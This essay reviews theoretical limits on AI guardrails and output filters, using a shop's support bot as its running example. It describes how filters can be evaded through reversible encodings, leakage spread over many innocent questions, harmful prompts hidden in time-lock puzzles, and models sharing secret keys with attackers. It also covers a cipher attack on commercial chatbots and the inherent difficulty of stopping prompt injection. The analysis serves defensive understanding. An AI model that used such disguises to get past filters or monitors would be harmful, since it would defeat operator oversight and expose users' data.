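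Many useful rules, such as lists of banned phrasings and regular expressions, are decidable, however, meaning that an algorithm can determine which texts they prohibit. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable. Otherwise, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts. By this standard, NVIDIA's pattern for social security numbers is a perfect guardrail, because it catches every text with that arrangement of digits and hyphens and no others. It fails in practice because the shop wanted to block social security numbers in any form.

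Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Turing's and Rice's undecidability results do not strictly apply to computers with finite memory or to texts of limited length. Amer and colleagues show that with a length limit, a perfect filter exists for any rule, because the number of possible texts is finite and a filter could in principle hold a list of the prohibited ones. Nobody could build that list, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, and someone would have to judge each of them correctly.

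A time limit also helps in theory. If a program may run for only *T* steps, a checker can find out what it does by running it for *T* steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly *T* steps on some programs. If an agent's code may run for an hour, checking it could take about an hour too.

This matters for agents that write and run code, but much less for a support bot, which mostly writes sentences. Deciding whether a sentence contains a phone number is far easier than predicting what a program will do, as long as the number is not encoded.

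### A code the filter does not know

The second argument in *LLM Censorship* does cover short texts. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes. It also assumes that a prohibited text stays prohibited when encoded if the reader can decode it, which is close to how the GDPR treats encoded personal data. Its last assumption is that the filter receives only the reply and has no information about which codes the reader can undo.

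Let *P* now be the set of permitted texts up to some length *n*, and let *g* be any reversible code. The second assumption becomes:

if *x* is not in *P*, then *g*(*x*) is not in *P*

Glukhov and colleagues prove that *P* must then contain either every text up to that length or none. Suppose the rule prohibits "Her number is 202-555-0143" and permits "The kettle comes in red". Some reversible code turns the first sentence into the second. A reader might know that code, so the filter has to prohibit the second sentence too, and by the same reasoning all other sentences.

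The conclusion is sound, but it assumes the reader might know a great deal. Somebody has to know this phone number already to agree on a code that turns it into a remark about a kettle. A code for someone who doesn't know the number needs a different codeword for each possible number. Glukhov and colleagues similarly note that a real attacker would need a code that works without knowing the reply in advance.

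A defender can limit how much a bot leaks in each reply by restricting it to a fixed set of approved replies. A nine-digit number carries about 30 bits of information, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. A bot that can only choose among eight replies conveys at most three bits at a time, so no single reply can convey the whole number, however it is encoded. Glukhov and colleagues discuss this kind of restriction and accept that it makes the model much less useful.

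The encoding theorem applies to filters that see only the reply. Glukhov and colleagues state that it would not apply to a filter that sees both the request and the reply, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. But if the user set up the code in an earlier session that the model remembers, the filter must also see that session.

Even so, ten of those three-bit replies could together carry the whole number. Glukhov and colleagues point out that as long as a bot has two permitted replies, a user could in theory extract any text one bit at a time, in separate conversations. This would require a model that follows the user's instructions reliably and an input filter that lets them through. More often, an attacker would ask several ordinary questions and combine the answers. The attacker then has to know how the pieces fit together, which is difficult for a complicated piece of software but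 easy for an address.

### Many answers that are harmless alone

If each answer is permitted, asking whether the filter let a prohibited one through is no longer useful. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much the answers help someone work out a prohibited fact. Let *p*₀ be the person's confidence in the correct answer before the conversation and *p*₁ the confidence afterwards. Then

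leakage = *p*₁ × ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.98 |
| 25% | 100% | 1.39 |

The logarithm measures how much confidence has grown, so it is the same in the first two rows, where confidence rises ninefold. Multiplying by *p*₁ gives those rows different values, to reflect that a person who is 0.9% sure still knows almost nothing.

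A defence meets the standard if the expected leakage stays below a limit ε for the worst question an attacker could ask, given a range of what the attacker might already know. The operator has to choose that range, which is difficult with personal data because an attacker may already know part of it, such as a neighbour who knows a customer's street and needs only the house number.

For *k* separate conversations, Glukhov and colleagues prove that

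total leakage ≤ *k*ε + *D*

where *D* covers the extra information that comes from combining the answers. It is zero if the answers are independent once the attacker's starting knowledge is taken as given, or if the model always answers the same question in the same way. The bound grows with every question, so an operator has to set a much lower limit per answer than for the total, or restrict the number of questions.

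The paper describes one defence that provably stays within the limit. It gives the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something empty:

*t* = min(ε / worst leakage from one answer, 1)

Honest users get the same fraction *t* of the model's usefulness. Suppose *D* is zero, the worst single answer could leak 2, and the shop will tolerate a total leakage of 0.1 over 20 questions. That allows 0.005 per answer, so *t* is 0.0025. If the shop applied the defence to every question, the bot would answer one in 400.

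No shop would run such a bot, and Glukhov and colleagues present the defence only as an illustration. They also prove a bound on usefulness for every defence that meets the standard. The bound means that a bot can stay useful only to the extent that honest users and attackers want to know different things. This is a problem for a chemistry tutoring bot, because students and poisoners need some of the same facts. The shop is less affected because its customers have no honest need for one another's addresses.

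In the paper's experiment, Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that Llama Guard 3, a trained detector from Meta, flagged as unsafe when asked directly. A small model then asked a larger one related, innocent-looking questions while the detector checked both sides of the exchange. Average leakage was between 0.38 and 0.95, depending on the subject and the small model. The detector flagged between 0.03 and 0.34 exchanges per attack, out of about six. An automated jailbreak tool produced less leakage on average and set off the detector more often, although one of the four comparisons was not statistically significant.

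Choosing the right option from a short list is much easier than writing usable instructions, so these figures probably overstate the danger in hazardous subjects. They may be more accurate for personal data, where the last step is often to choose among a few candidates. Glukhov and colleagues also draw a parallel with privacy research. Organisations used to remove names from datasets and call them anonymous, until researchers identified people from combinations of the remaining details.

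### A filter with less computing power

A filter that reads the whole conversation may have all the information it needs and still lack the time to use it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, turned this into a theorem. It has four main premises:

1. The filter uses far less computation than the model it protects.
2. Its designers can try prompts on the model but cannot inspect the model's internals.
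3. It passes nearly all innocent prompts, and these vary a great deal.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is a sealed message that takes little work to create but a fixed, much larger amount to open. The steps for opening it must be done one after another, so extra processors don't help. Cryptographers proposed the first one in 1996. Nobody has proved that it is secure, but it has held up against ordinary computers for decades. A quantum computer could break the original version, but newer versions rest on a problem that cryptographers expect to be hard for quantum computers too.

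The idea of the proof is that a harmful request can sit inside a puzzle that the model has time to open and the filter doesn't. The filter can't simply block everything that looks like a puzzle, because the proof also makes the whole prompt look like an innocent one. For any such filter,

|Pr(blocks a hidden harmful prompt) − Pr(blocks an innocent prompt)| ≤ δ

where δ is very small if the puzzle is secure. A filter that blocks 1% of innocent prompts will therefore block about 1% of the hidden ones. Within the world of the theorem, nearly all of these prompts get through.

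The theorem concerns a specially built model, though. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by the paper's co-author Greg Gluch, that for every ordinary model, someone can construct an altered version that recognises hidden prompts, decodes them and obeys. The theorem does not show that the ordinary model would do so. An attacker facing a standard commercial chatbot therefore has to find a disguise that this particular model can decode.

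Researchers have proved that no weak filter can protect every possible model, but not that every existing product has a hole. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology, which is too strong if read as a claim about each existing product.

Ball and colleagues defend the artificial model on two grounds. First, an outside body that imposes a filter without access to the model needs one that works for any model, so a single counterexample is enough. Second, contrived weaknesses have later become real ones, such as the flaw that attackers used in 2016 to steal over $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts. The first argument is convincing for a regulator who wants to certify a filter without seeing the model, but less so for a shop that runs one known model.

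A later practical attack, inspired by the theorem, used a simple cipher instead of real cryptography and obtained prohibited answers from several commercial chatbots. Quanta Magazine describes the attack as getting past the chatbots' filters, but *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the revised conference version of the paper, describes it as defeating safety mechanisms inside the models. If the paper's description is correct, the attack supports the general idea that disguised requests can work, but is weaker evidence about external filters.

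### A filter as capable as the model

The first premise is realistic, since operators want filters to be fast and cheap to run. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters as deciding quickly after a fairly shallow reading, while the model can reason at length. The obvious remedy is to give the filter more computing power.

The theorem applies only to filters that use far less computation than the model. If the model takes *t* steps, the proof covers filters that take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is now some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the proof would cover only filters that take well under a million. It therefore doesn't rule out a filter that matches the model, or even one with a tenth of the model's computing power. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must put at least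 as many resources into safety as into capability, which goes further than the theorem does.

The theorem also does not show that an equally capable filter would work. Marinov and Fitzgerald give two reasons why such a filter is unattractive anyway: if the operator trusts it, it could replace the model, and if not, the operator has two models to worry about. The first reason is stronger for a general chatbot used as a filter than for a filter trained only to judge text, because the latter may be capable without being able to do the model's job.

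Ball and colleagues also prove versions that hold even against filters with more computing power than the model, as long as the filters' running time grows at a manageable rate. In one version, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In another, the model has a private key and publishes the matching public key. Reading the whole conversation would not help a filter, because the key it lacks is inside the model. These versions require a model that cooperates with the attacker, so they apply more to sabotage than to ordinary misuse.

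For output filters, Ball and colleagues show that, given any model, they can construct another model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can separate the harmful replies from the safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The harm appears only later, when somebody with more time works on the reply. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem in another framework, which makes it easier to see that the proof changes the definition of harm along with the model. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. A phone number in plain digits is easy to recognise, but one that the user can decode only later might not be.

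Ball and colleagues argue from these results that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment, meaning that no outside filter can supply the judgment a capable model lacks. The proof supports this for filters that don't use the model's internal workings, but it does not cover checks that read the model's internal activations, like Anthropic's probe. Ball and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to the model's internals.

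### Worst cases and failure rates

Two statements are easy to confuse. For a filter *F*:

- Some prohibited text gets through: there is at least one prohibited *x* that *F* passes.
- Most prohibited texts get through: Pr(*F* passes *x*) > ½, when *x* is drawn at random from the prohibited texts that *F* actually receives.

An impossibility proof usually shows only that some text can get past a filter. The evasion rate, which is the probability that a text gets past, could still be 90%, 1% or even zero if that text never arrives. The theorem on weak filters shows that most hidden prompts get through, but only for its own model and its own supply of prompts. It does not estimate how common such prompts are in real traffic.

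Amer and colleagues prove that undecidability sets no minimum on a filter's average error. For any fixed distribution of texts and any margin, such as one in a million, some filter blocks every prohibited text and wrongly blocks a permitted one with a probability below that margin. The filter stores the right answers for a finite set of texts that covers almost everything likely to appear, and blocks all other texts. The proof shows only that such a filter exists. Building it would require finding the right answers, and no single algorithm can do this for every such set when the rule is undecidable.

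Pérez-Acle studied typical cases by simulation, using 2.2 million random programs. The difficulty came from programs designed to cause it and rarely from random ones. Random programs don't closely resemble the code that agents write, so this result doesn't give operators a failure rate either. It does suggest that the danger depends mainly on whether someone is trying to defeat the filter.

Attackers do try, and they change the distribution by looking for whatever the filter misses. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound for this:

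expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a prohibited reply past the filter, and λ is the minimum cost of such a reply. Suppose one message in 500 comes from an attacker, one in 100 of those succeeds, and each resulting leak costs the shop at least $5,000. The expected loss is then at least 10 cents per message, or $1,000 a day for 10,000 messages, even if the filter is nearly perfect on everyday traffic. The theorems don't supply these three numbers, so the shop must estimate them from tests and records.

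Other recent proofs have the same limitation. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI guardrails and concerns what they can guarantee, not how often they fail. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) shows that perfect protection against prompt injection is impossible in models that process instructions and data together without an enforced separation. Part of its argument is that finite training cannot certify the same behaviour across infinitely many ways of writing the same thing. A detector could therefore pass the consistency test Robust Intelligence proposed on any number of paraphrases and still fail on the next one.

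The same paper compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, an old software flaw in which a program writes data past the end of the space reserved for it. Programmers spent decades reducing the damage with layers of partial defences, many of them well worth having, and later adopted languages that prevent most such errors by design.

### Where a guarantee is still possible

Some guarantees are weak enough to be consistent with all of these theorems. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it sees every action and can stop it. For example, no filter can always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever email the customer list to an outside address. A monitor doesn't have to predict this, because it can check the address against an approved list each time the program tries to send an email.

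Pérez-Acle shows that confidentiality is harder to verify than a ban on actions. If a program performs a banned action, anyone watching will eventually see it. A program is confidential if it publishes the same thing whichever of two secrets it has, and no procedure can always confirm that a leaky program leaks, or always confirm that a safe one is safe. Outputs that match so far may differ later, and a program that seems to have stopped may only be slow. A program that never receives the secret is automatically confidential.

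Pérez-Acle also suggests no longer requiring a verdict on every program. A gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and it may allow or refuse anything in between. In the shop's case, it might have to let the bot look up the customer's own order and explain the returns policy, but stop it from reading other customers' records. If a customer asks the bot for a poem about kettles, the shop can accept either decision.
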